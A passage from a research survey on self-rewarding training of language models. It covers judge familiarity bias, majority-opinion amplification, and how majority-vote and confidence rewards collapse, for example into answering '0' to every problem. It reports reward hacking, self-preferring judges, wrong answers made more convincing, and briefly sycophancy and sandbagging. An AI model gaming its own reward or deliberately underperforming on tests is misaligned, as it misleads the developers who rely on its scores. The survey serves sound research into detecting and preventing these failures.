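A judge could also favour typical candidates without recognising who wrote them. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and is low when the model gives each successive token a high probability. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they could test rewarded low-perplexity answers more than people did, by similar amounts whether or not the judge had written the answer. They concluded that self-preference may just be a preference for familiar text. Two samples from the same policy differ in familiarity even though they share an author, so such a preference could still favour one over the other.

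It could also compound. Suppose that the judge's reward is an answer's quality $Q(y)$ plus a small bonus $\lambda\log\pi_t(y)$ for being likely under the current policy. An ideal round with soft labels then gives

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\,e^{Q/\beta}$$

A fixed bias adds the same amount to an answer's log odds each round, but the familiarity bonus adds more each round because earlier rounds have already made the familiar answer more likely. With $\lambda=0.02$ and $\beta=0.1$, an answer that starts out twice as likely as an equally good rival is 4 times as likely after four rounds and about 20 times after eight. This is the sharpening described earlier, but here it comes from a judge that is supposed to grade quality.

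Familiarity probably explains part of judges' preference for their own answers, but not all of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that judges gave the tokens in answers from their own model family a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from other families. Adjusting for likelihood removed 61% of the preference for the judge's own family. Pombal and colleagues found less support for this explanation. Even among the answers with the lowest perplexity, judges were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failing programs as those of other models.

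Whether training changes the judge's preferences matters more for the loop. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models' writing with their judging across the stages of post-training. Their writing became more predictable, but their preference for predictable writing barely changed. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that $\lambda$ need not grow as the policy trains. But even with a constant $\lambda$, the bias compounds if the judge measures familiarity by its own current probabilities. The study measured predictability with a separate reader model, so it doesn't show whether the kind of text that is familiar to the judge changes along with its writing.

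### Minority opinions and narrower writing

A loop that favours whatever is already common could also squeeze out minority opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured part of this process using survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They varied each group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps and trained three base models with several combinations of methods.

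Every combination amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training, so a group with a majority of the training answers had an even larger majority of the model's answers. Supervised training and sequences ending in DPO amplified it most. When the model reasoned before answering, the groups' shares of its answers stayed close to their shares of the training data. On questions that the training hadn't covered, the model still leaned towards the majority group, but less strongly.

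Removing a leaning was harder than creating one. A second round of supervised training on balanced answers restored equal treatment, but DPO on balanced answers left the model close to where it started. If people prefer each of two answers half the time, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is zero, so the policy should keep the reference model's odds. Balanced labels therefore preserve any leaning the reference already has. Models with an extreme leaning needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle. Replaying balanced human data in a DPO loop may thus fail to undo a leaning that the policy has already acquired.

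These experiments took their labels from surveys, not from the policy. The same amplification could repeat in every round if a policy's slightly lopsided answers became its next training set, but the experiments did not test this.

Style can narrow in a similar way. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that post-trained models write less varied text than their base versions, partly because people prefer familiar text. Human labels can therefore start the narrowing before any self-labelling begins. But a growing bias doesn't always make the text more uniform. Roe and colleagues found that as superstition grew under continual DPO, the average number of plausible next tokens rose at first. It dropped sharply only in the three runs that also lost much of their coherence.

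### Which biases have grown in loops?

| Bias | Evidence of growth over repeated rounds | What chose the winners |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Average length more than doubled in two self-rewarding rounds | The policy's own grades |
| Lenient grading | The average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 in meta-rewarding | The policy, judging its own judgments |
| Superstition, bliss, misanthropy | Growth under continual DPO | A rule that the newest model wins |
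| Sycophancy | Growth in a few supervised runs, often lost on repetition | Nothing, since the models only imitated earlier answers |
| Familiar wording | Inferred from judges' tastes | – |
| Majority opinions | Inferred from training on survey answers | – |

Length bias has the best support, since the uncorrected implicit reward in DICE also favoured longer responses. Roe and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ren and others, which proves in a simplified model that repeated training amplifies a learner's initial biases and shows this for length in a DPO experiment. Of two other studies they cite, one found growing political bias in GPT-2 and the other found a growing preference for a model's own writing. The political study trained GPT-2 on its own documents without preference labels, so its result concerns repeated imitation.

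Sycophancy is the most worrying of the less certain cases, because users and graders may reward it. Roe and colleagues think it could well grow when a company keeps updating a model on user feedback. They also say that rewarding cautious answers in training could reinforce sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests of its abilities. They advise developers to track undesirable traits that graders tend to like, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging, since a rising preference score won't reveal them.

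## Can a model cheat a reward it gives itself?

A model can raise the reward it gives itself without improving its answers, though this involves no deception. The developer wants correct or helpful answers, but a self-assigned reward measures agreement between samples, confidence, or how much the last round of training raised an answer's probability. Training raises whatever the reward measures, which improves the answers only while that measure correlates with quality.

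Suppose a majority vote sets the reward. If a share $m$ of the samples for a prompt reach the most common answer, the average reward is $m$. When that answer is right, accuracy is also $m$, so raising one raises the other. When it is wrong, accuracy can't exceed $1-m$, and a perfect reward means that every sample is wrong. The policy can also earn a perfect reward by ignoring the prompt. If its usual answers match the majority 60% of the time on average, giving the answer "1" to every prompt raises its average reward from 0.6 to 1.

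### A run that ended in "1"

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without using the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions per problem, and those whose final answer matched the majority earned the reward. For comparison, the paper ran the same training with the true answers and tested both versions on competition problems outside the training sets.

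At its best, self-training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on each of three training sets. On two of them it did about as well as training with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 updates, reached about 75% of the accuracy that training with true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. When it collapsed, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. By update 1,200, the model answered 1 to every problem, and one complete reply was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

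The collapse also happened after more than two passes through the 12,000 training problems of the MATH benchmark, and on DAPO with a different model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

The objective included a KL penalty, but its coefficient of 0.001 was too small to have much effect. Suppose the original model gave some short reply a log-probability of −100, making it extremely unlikely. Always giving that reply would reduce the reward by at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, while unanimous agreement in the example above adds 0.4.

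The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks, which preserves the gains but doesn't extend them. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on every test set, so Shafayat and colleagues could choose the stopping point with a labelled sample of about 174 problems, or 1% of DAPO.

They also tried taking the majority votes once, from the original model, and storing them as fixed labels. Training then stayed stable and reached accuracy comparable to that of the self-labelled run, so in this experiment updating the labels during training added instability and little benefit. The stored votes act as a fixed external standard, even though the same model produced them. They also differ from problem to problem, so giving the same answer every time no longer earns a high reward.

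Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also avoided collapse, at least for three passes, about as many updates as one pass through the full set. The model became about as accurate as one trained on all of DAPO with true answers. Choosing the easy problems doesn't require labels, since selecting those on which the original model's samples agreed most often also worked. The self-assigned reward soon settled at about 0.9, so the model could gain little by always giving the same answer, but it also had little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues warn that a longer run could still collapse.

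Agreement did no such harm when the model trained directly on only the 30 problems of a 2024 competition. Its samples ended up agreeing on nearly every problem, yet accuracy stayed high. The model had probably settled on a separate answer for each problem before it could start giving the same answer to all of them. Once all the samples for a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so the update has nothing left to reinforce.

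### Right working, wrong answer

The collapsed model in that experiment wrote gibberish before its boxed answer, but a model can also collapse while still reasoning correctly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) shows this in a majority-vote run with Qwen2.5-3B. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution with 100 grams of water, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another problem, it derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. Both solutions come from update 846, by which time the model gave the same final answer to every problem. Because all the samples agreed, each earned the full reward.

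Rahman and colleagues tested several small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and science. Majority voting gave lasting improvement only with Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained on about a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while and collapsed after about 500 updates. A Llama model got worse on mathematics even as its training reward rose. Rewarding self-certainty, a confidence measure described earlier, led to collapse in every setting, including with Qwen2.5-Math.

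Wrong labels alone don't explain these failures. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains even when up to 70% of the labels were wrong. Those labels stayed fixed and varied between problems, so answering 0 to every problem would have earned very little reward.

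What the model had learned before reinforcement learning mattered more. When Rahman and colleagues trained on just eight mathematics problems with true answers, Llama came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 updates and gained 11 points on a standard test. Qwen2.5-Math took 302 updates to get that close to its own maximum and gained 30 points. Llama's solutions were more varied, but the working in them often didn't support the final answer, even when that answer was correct. The researchers conclude that Llama was memorising answers.

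They could partly repair this in advance. A base Llama model improved under majority voting after they fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't help. Combining the written reasoning with extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the improvement larger. The repair uses outside information, because they kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer. It may also only postpone collapse, because a standard run in the paper lasts 496 updates, about as long as Qwen2.5-3B looked healthy.

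The reward could take the reasoning into account, since a model can reason correctly and still write 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cuts each solution into steps and measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer after every step. A solution gets a higher reward if its steps favour its own final answer early and don't shift towards another answer late. This would penalise the sugar solution, whose steps point to 68.4, but only if another sample gave 68.4 as its answer. Once every sample ends with 0, there is no other candidate to compare. The probabilities also come from the model being trained, and a model that always ends with 0 may come to assign that answer a high probability at every step. On ordinary tests, the method did about as well as training with true answers. For example, a small Llama model scored 51.2% on a mathematics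 benchmark with this method and 51.8% with true answers.

### Labels from another wording or a slower model

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, try to prevent collapse by taking the majority vote from samples other than the ones being rewarded. In one version, a larger model rewords each problem without changing its answer. The policy answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. In another, the labels come from a teacher, a second copy of the model whose parameters move slowly towards the policy's. At each update they move about 1% of the way at first, and hardly at all by the end of training.

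Rephrasing kept training stable on MATH, but the policy still collapsed on a 14,000-problem version of DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the rewritten MATH problems differed more from their originals than the rewritten DAPO problems did. DAPO's difficulty is at least as likely an explanation, since Shafayat and colleagues also saw faster collapse on it without any rephrasing. Rephrasing also doesn't remove the basic shortcut, because a policy that answers 0 to both wordings still earns full reward.

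The slow teacher prevented collapse on every training set tested. A policy that starts writing 0 gets no reward for it until the teacher's majority answer is also 0. The shortcut could still work if the teacher eventually learned to answer 0. The DAPO runs lasted about 330 updates, or three passes through the problems, so they don't show what happens in much longer training.

Stability also let the model learn for longer. With the slow teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on DAPO scored 91.9% on primary-school problems (GSM8K) and 14.3% on the AIME 2024 competition. With plain majority voting it scored 64.1% and 9.2%, even though Zhang and colleagues used a checkpoint from before the collapse. Training with true answers gave 85.1% and 20.6%, so true answers still helped considerably on the harder problems.

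A frozen teacher was also stable, but its label accuracy stayed at about 25%, while the slow teacher's steadily improved. With plain majority voting, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. On an 8-billion-parameter model, using the slow teacher instead of the frozen one added 0.4 to 5.6 points on the four mathematics tests. The teacher can therefore benefit from the policy's progress if it is updated slowly enough.

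### How far the damage spreads

Zhang and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter model on other tasks before and after it collapsed on mathematics. They compared majority voting with two rewards for confidence: self-certainty and low entropy. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next token.

| Test | Self-certainty | Low entropy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 68.4 → 2.8 | 76.6 → 2.8 | 73.4 → 2.8 |
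| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 25.9 → 14.2 | 26.4 → 18.6 | 26.2 → 24.4 |
| Reasoning about code (CRUX) | 50.1 → 8.1 | 50.8 → 31.8 | 53.0 → 52.8 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48.8 → 29.7 | 50.2 → 28.1 | 51.1 → 50.2 |

All three rewards ruined the model's performance in mathematics, but majority voting did little damage elsewhere. With the confidence rewards, the model learned to repeat a few highly probable tokens, and it did so on other tasks too. With majority voting, it mainly learned to put a wrong answer in the final-answer box, which the other tests don't use. In one solution, it correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142, then concluded that the value was 0.

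This mild outcome comes from one model and may not be typical. The collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' study had stopped reasoning altogether, which would probably make it worse at code too.

### Judges that grade in words

A model prompted to judge its own output can produce reward hacking without any training. In the self-refinement case mentioned at the start, the evaluation score kept rising as the writing got worse, even though the weights never changed and the writer only revised its text in response to feedback in its prompt. Unlike a trained habit, this kind of hacking disappears when a new conversation starts.

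Training on the judge's grades can make the habit permanent, as in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, where Gemma's wrong answers became harder to catch. This failure is subtler than answering 0 to every question. A judge that reads the problem can see that 0 is usually a poor answer, so the policy earns more reward from wrong answers that look right.

In ordinary self-rewarding, the DPO pairs contain answers, not grades, so the model can't learn directly from them to give itself five out of five. Meta-rewarding did train the model on its own judgments. The grades it gave rose gradually, but its chat answers kept improving on outside tests, so inflated grades aren't proof of reward hacking.

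### How a developer would notice

Several signs of collapse are visible without a single correct answer.

| Signal | What happened in failing runs | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assigned reward | Jumped as accuracy collapsed | It also rises in healthy runs, and stayed near 0.9 on easy problems |
| KL divergence from the original model | Jumped at the same point | Successful training also increases it |
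| Answer length | Fell under majority voting, and reached the limit under the entropy reward | The direction depends on the reward |
| Same final answer to unrelated problems | Became universal | It misses wrong answers that vary by problem |
| Final answer contradicts the reasoning | Appeared in majority-vote runs | Someone, or another model, has to read the solutions |

Counting repeated final answers is probably the best of these checks for mathematics, because it measures the shortcut directly and takes almost no compute. The jumps in reward and KL divergence are less useful as early warnings, since they appeared at the same time as the collapse. A developer can still use them to decide when to stop and return to an earlier checkpoint.

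A run can also fail without obvious signs. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the AIME 2024 problems with majority-vote labels. Agreement between samples rose much faster than in a run with true answers, and accuracy levelled off at around update 125, after agreement had reached its limit. By then the model was giving consistent but wrong answers to many problems. Its samples alone could not be used to tell those problems from the ones it had solved, and the rise in agreement looked unusually fast only in comparison with the run that used true answers. Yang and colleagues give less weight to problems on which the samples produce very few distinct answers. Together with a better voting rule, this raised average accuracy on three tests by about two points.

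Detecting confident mistakes therefore requires some correct answers from outside the loop. A small set is enough to catch a collapse. With 174 problems and one answer to each, measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the collapses above lowered accuracy by far more than that. Detecting a slow decline of two or three points would require a larger set or many samples per problem. Code and knowledge benchmarks can't replace these answers, because their scores hardly changed after the majority-vote collapse. Open-ended chat has no answer key, so the developer has to use fresh human comparisons that are kept out of training.

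## Why do some self-rewarded runs collapse while others stay stable?

The same majority-vote reward ruined a model trained on the 17,398 DAPO problems but did not harm one trained on 30 competition problems. Two papers from 2026 explain this differently. He et al. analyse one problem at a time and trace the outcome to whether the model's first majority answer is right. Peize Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* traces it to parameters that all the problems share.

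### One problem at a time

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's solution to a problem ends in the majority answer. As derived earlier, the ideal update under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each solution by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The majority-vote reward $r$ is 1 for solutions that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest, so the odds of the majority answer grow by a constant factor:

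$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, which makes the factor about 2.7, and the most common answer starts at 40% on each of two problems. That answer is correct on the first problem but wrong on the second, where the correct answer starts at 30%.

| Ideal updates | Share of majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
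|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 93% | 3% |

The model earns the same reward on both problems throughout.

He et al. prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same in every round and each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal one. In the limit, the model produces only solutions that end in its first majority answer, in the same relative proportions as at the start. If every update reaches the ideal, the share of other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, by contrast, concludes that the initial model's influence fades over the rounds.

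In the theorem, the KL penalty is measured from the latest policy, which changes during training. If the penalty always referred to the original model, the odds would grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ only once, and the majority answer's probability in the example would stop rising at 64%. That protection disappears when $\beta$ is small. He et al. tried a penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, which would let the odds grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 updates. Most of their runs had no KL penalty.

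They checked the theorem by training on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The leading answers started with shares of 7% to 15% and passed 98% within 50 updates. Ordinary runs use eight samples per vote. An answer with a 7% share is missing from more than half of such groups, so the first assumption is much less likely to hold there.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 problems, again one at a time, with the average log-probability of the tokens as the reward. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred. On the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

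The theorem doesn't explain a fall in average accuracy, though. If every problem settles on its first majority answer, accuracy across a dataset settles at the share of problems where that answer was right. For the two problems in the table, average accuracy climbs from 35% to 50% and stays there. Real runs have ended both above and below this level. When He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it reached an average accuracy of 68.1%, although a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the original model scored only 50.8%. Training on some problems evidently improved accuracy on others in this run and reduced it in the collapsed runs. The theorem leaves out both effects because it analyzes each problem in isolation.

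### Early gains, then decline

For their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO and tested it on three mathematics competitions. Training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with true answers, but later accuracy fell while the self-assigned reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the data.

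Taking more votes per problem made runs collapse sooner. Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 updates and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole first pass. A larger sample identifies the majority answer more reliably, but it also reinforces that answer more consistently.

The experiments covered five self-assigned rewards, which failed in three ways:

| Reward | What happened |
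|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | Repetition |
| Low entropy at each token | Repetition |

The way the rewards are calculated explains the last three rows. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so a policy can raise that probability by writing less. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes that incentive but encourages padding with predictable text. Suppose an answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5. Doubling its length with a repeated phrase whose tokens average −0.01 raises the overall average to about −0.26.

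Training on self-certainty looked stable in the comparison of the five rewards, but Rahman and colleagues saw it collapse in every setting they tried. The comparison lasted one pass, about 270 updates, and may have ended too early to show a collapse.

The results in He et al. don't show that every run eventually collapses, although the paper calls collapse inevitable. In a small Qwen model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout training, while the share for the corresponding base model fell to nearly zero by update 200. A base Llama model failed by update 40. Larger models weren't necessarily more stable, since Qwen3-4B became unstable sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

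### The number of problems

To test the effect of dataset size, He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO with 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking. When He and colleagues repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

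Because the number of updates was fixed, each problem in the smallest set came up 600 times, compared with about once in the largest. This gave the small-set models more than enough practice to settle on an answer to every problem. He and colleagues suggest that the small-set models memorised answers without changing their general behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model supports this only weakly, because it reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, which seems a small difference between a stable model and a collapsed one.

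Wrong majority answers weren't enough to cause collapse. In another run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 updates, every label was still wrong, but accuracy on two competition tests had improved. Learning those wrong answers can't explain the improvement. The model may have learned to write solutions in the expected format, which He and colleagues cite as one explanation for early gains in such training.

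Fixed labels can also fail. The researchers collected eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, assigned fixed rewards by majority vote and made 1,024 updates on that batch. The majority-vote reward reached 1 while accuracy on all three competition tests dropped to zero. Stored votes kept Shafayat and colleagues' run stable, but that run trained on fresh solutions. This difference suggests that reusing old samples can be as damaging as updating the labels.

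### Collapse as a test of the model

He and colleagues measure when a run collapses using the Model Collapse Step, the update at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the rewards that true answers would give. They propose it as a way to predict, using little compute, how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers.

Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later under self-reward gained more from ordinary training. With settings that speed up collapse, the models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. The seven tests took 662 updates and about 1.2 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.7 billion tokens for the full training runs. Because the three earliest collapses were so close together, the result is better evidence that the test can separate weak candidates from strong ones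 than that it can rank similar models.

The test, as He and colleagues define it, needs true answers because it compares each self-assigned reward with the true one, although they say it needs none. A developer without true answers would have to use a substitute, such as the point at which the model gives the same answer to every problem.

### Why more problems can be worse

Ding's explanation starts from the fact that some parameters move all of a model's answers in the same direction. One might make the number 0 more likely whatever the question, for example, or make every answer shorter. In his simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem $i$ are

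$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where $u_i$ is a parameter that belongs to that problem, $v$ is a parameter that all the problems share, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each answer. The model draws three samples per problem and rewards the majority. If it answers + with probability $p$, the average push towards + is $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive when + is ahead and negative when it is behind. With a learning rate $\eta$, training changes the log-odds at the rate

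$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\frac1N\sum_j F(z_j)$$

The first term comes from the problem's own parameter. Training updates this parameter only when that problem comes up, so it gets $1/N$ of the updates. The second term comes from the shared parameter, which training updates on every problem, so this term doesn't shrink as $N$ grows.

If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, their pushes on $v$ cancel. But sampling is random, and sooner or later $v$ moves slightly towards +. The problems that lean towards + then push harder and those that lean towards − push less, so the total favours + and $v$ moves further. This feedback works only while the preferred answer's probability is below about 79%. Above that, a problem pushes less as its preferred answer becomes more probable, and the imbalance shrinks.

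Collapse therefore depends on a race. If the problems make up their minds first, each keeps its own answer. If the shared imbalance grows fast enough, it carries them all to the same answer. Adding problems slows the first process and leaves the second unchanged. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random imbalance, $a$ is the log-odds of each problem's preferred answer at the start, $F(a)$ is the push at that confidence, and $F^*$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096. The numerator is about 2.6 in simulations. With $\lambda=0.1$ and preferred answers starting at 62% probability, the formula gives a critical size of about 510, and the simulated transition occurred at 536. Raising the starting probability to 69% would triple the critical size, as would reducing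 $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.058.

In these simulations, the initial majority answer was right on 80% of problems. Above the critical size, accuracy fell to 50% while the self-assigned reward approached 1. When every problem started above the 79% level, no answers changed, even with ten times as much training.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answers are right. This fits the stable run on 32 wrongly answered problems, and Shafayat and colleagues' result that training on problems where the samples already agreed avoided collapse. The two theories thus describe separate failures. A wrong majority locks in an error on one problem, while a shared imbalance makes the model give the same answer to every problem.

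### A test on a small network

Real networks also have a protective effect that the simplified model lacks, because sharpening one problem's answer can help sharpen the others' in their own directions. Ding replaces $\lambda^2N$ in the theory with

$$\frac{N k_u}{k_d+N k_s}$$

where $k_u$ measures how much training on one problem pushes all the others towards the same answer, $k_s$ how much it pushes them towards the answers they already prefer, and $k_d$ the part of the effect specific to the problem itself. As $N$ grows, the expression levels off at $k_u/k_s$. If that ratio is low enough, no number of problems causes collapse.

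He tested this on a two-layer Transformer that decided whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, it trained on majority votes alone. One version ran on both the original input and a copy with the halves swapped, then took the difference between the outputs. This removed the shared direction, because any change that favoured the same answer on every input cancelled out.

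| Network | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 190 of 252 |
| Shared direction removed | 0 of 168 |
| Weak shared direction added back | 132 of 168 |
| Strong shared direction added back | 335 of 336 |

This is good causal evidence because the same network became stable or unstable when Ding removed or restored one ingredient. Dataset size also mattered as predicted. One ordinary network collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

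The theory was much worse at predicting particular runs. Ding measured each network before self-training and simulated what should happen. The simulations and the outcomes were on the same side of a 50% chance of collapse in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have scored 73%. The simulations ranked risky runs above safe ones fairly well, but they put the average chance of collapse at 46% when it was actually 71%. For one confident network, the theory predicted essentially no growth in the shared imbalance, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

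The measured quantities change during training, which is part of the trouble. In one network, the protective effect $k_s$ relative to $k_d$ fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in one pass through the data. Such changes don't explain why the confident networks failed, because their values changed little.

Ding has not tested the theory on a pretrained language model, and one of its predictions seems to conflict with He and colleagues' results. Drawing more samples per problem raised the critical number of problems in Ding's simulations, but made collapse happen sooner in He and colleagues' Qwen runs. These results could both be true if drawing more samples makes collapse rarer but faster, though no experiment has tested this.

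### When exploration helps

If collapse comes from too much agreement, one remedy is to reward disagreement. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how large that reward has to be. They use "exploration" to mean any training term that keeps the policy spread over several answers. Their theory covers one problem at a time, so "collapse" means that the policy settles on one answer to that problem, even if the answer is correct.

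Suppose a question has $n$ possible answers, each answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and a term of strength $c$ pulls the policy towards giving all answers equally often. Three regimes follow:

| Strength of exploration | For ten answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1/n$ | Below 0.10 | The policy settles on one answer |
| Between the two limits | 0.10 to 0.28 | The starting point decides |
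| Above $n/(4(n-1))$ | Above 0.28 | The policy stays spread out, and a collapsed one spreads out again |

In the middle regime, preventing collapse is easier than reversing it. If the leading answer starts with a share $M$ below one half and the other answers are equally likely, prevention requires $c>\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$. This threshold is 0.18 when the leader's share is 20% and 0.27 when it is 40%, so intervening later requires a larger $c$.

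For majority voting, Hwang and Hwang study a bonus for rare answers, equal to $c$ times the negative logarithm of the answer's share of the group. If seven samples in a group of eight agree, each of the seven gets $1+c\log(8/7)$ and the dissenter gets $c\log 8$. The dissenter gets the larger reward if $c\log 7>1$, or $c$ is above about 0.51. For a group of $G$ samples with one dissenter, the threshold is $1/\log(G-1)$.

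Many training programs then divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation. With seven ones and a zero, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the advantage of agreeing. The division also scales up any bonus added to the reward beforehand, but not one added afterwards, which therefore has to be two to three times larger.

The test used 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the most common initial answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the tracked problems had collapsed onto one answer after 200 updates. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut this to at most 2% in all six runs, while adding the same bonus after the division had almost no effect. Further runs showed that one threshold lies between 0.45 and 0.6 (predicted 0.51) and the other between 1.2 and 1.8 (predicted 1.4).

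Preventing collapse had a cost in accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy of one answer | At least one of 32 correct | Best of 32, chosen by an outside reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority vote | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

Training without the bonus brought accuracy to 48%, near the 50% that He and colleagues' theorem implies when half the initial majorities are right. The bonus kept correct minority answers available for a later check but removed nearly all the improvement in single answers. When an outside reward model chose among 32 answers, the untrained model did better than either trained model.

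An exploration term that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that any such term leaves the answers in the same order of probability, at least when each problem has its own parameters. In their model, raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast the run collapses. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that higher temperatures delayed collapse for several rewards.

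The researchers tested release on a simpler task, in which a Qwen model answered each of 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. In four runs, as they slowly increased the exploration term, the collapsed model's answers spread out again at or very near the predicted strength. They didn't try to release a model that had collapsed on free-form mathematics. The collapsed model had settled on the same letter for most questions, which is the kind of shared movement Ding describes, here in a pretrained language model.

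Ding tried a related remedy against that shared movement, a bonus for using + and − about equally often across problems. It stopped the small network from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy stayed near chance because the network adopted another rule that produced balanced answers but was unrelated to the sums.

### Collapse without any reward

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) drew wide attention to the broader kind of model collapse, in which each generation of models imitates text from the one before.

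Sampling loses information. If a kind of sentence has a probability of 0.001, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that reproduces that sample exactly will then never produce it again. Errors can also arise because the network may be unable to represent the data or training may not find the best fit. Rare cases disappear first, and in the simplest theoretical model the process ends with a single repeated output.

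When a model only imitates its own outputs, an answer with a 40% share has a 40% chance of eventually taking over, because imitation favours no answer on average. If that answer is the most common one, a majority vote over many samples picks it almost every time. Self-rewarding therefore moves the model in a consistent direction, and much faster than imitation does.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model, with Wikipedia text. Performance worsened when each generation learned only from its predecessor's output, but much less when 10% of the original text stayed in the training data. The models in the second setup also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original text may not account for the whole difference.

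*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) challenged the assumption that each generation discards the earlier data. If each generation trains on the original text plus the output of all earlier generations, test error in a simplified model stays below a fixed limit, however many generations follow. Experiments with several kinds of model supported this result.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of which conflict. By their reading, the error in the OPT-125m experiment rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which counts as collapse under some definitions but not others. They consider the most dramatic forecasts unrealistic but the loss of rare cases a real danger.

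Training without any human data may not cause collapse either. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the other model draws only on stable sources. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) makes the broader claim that collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated text.

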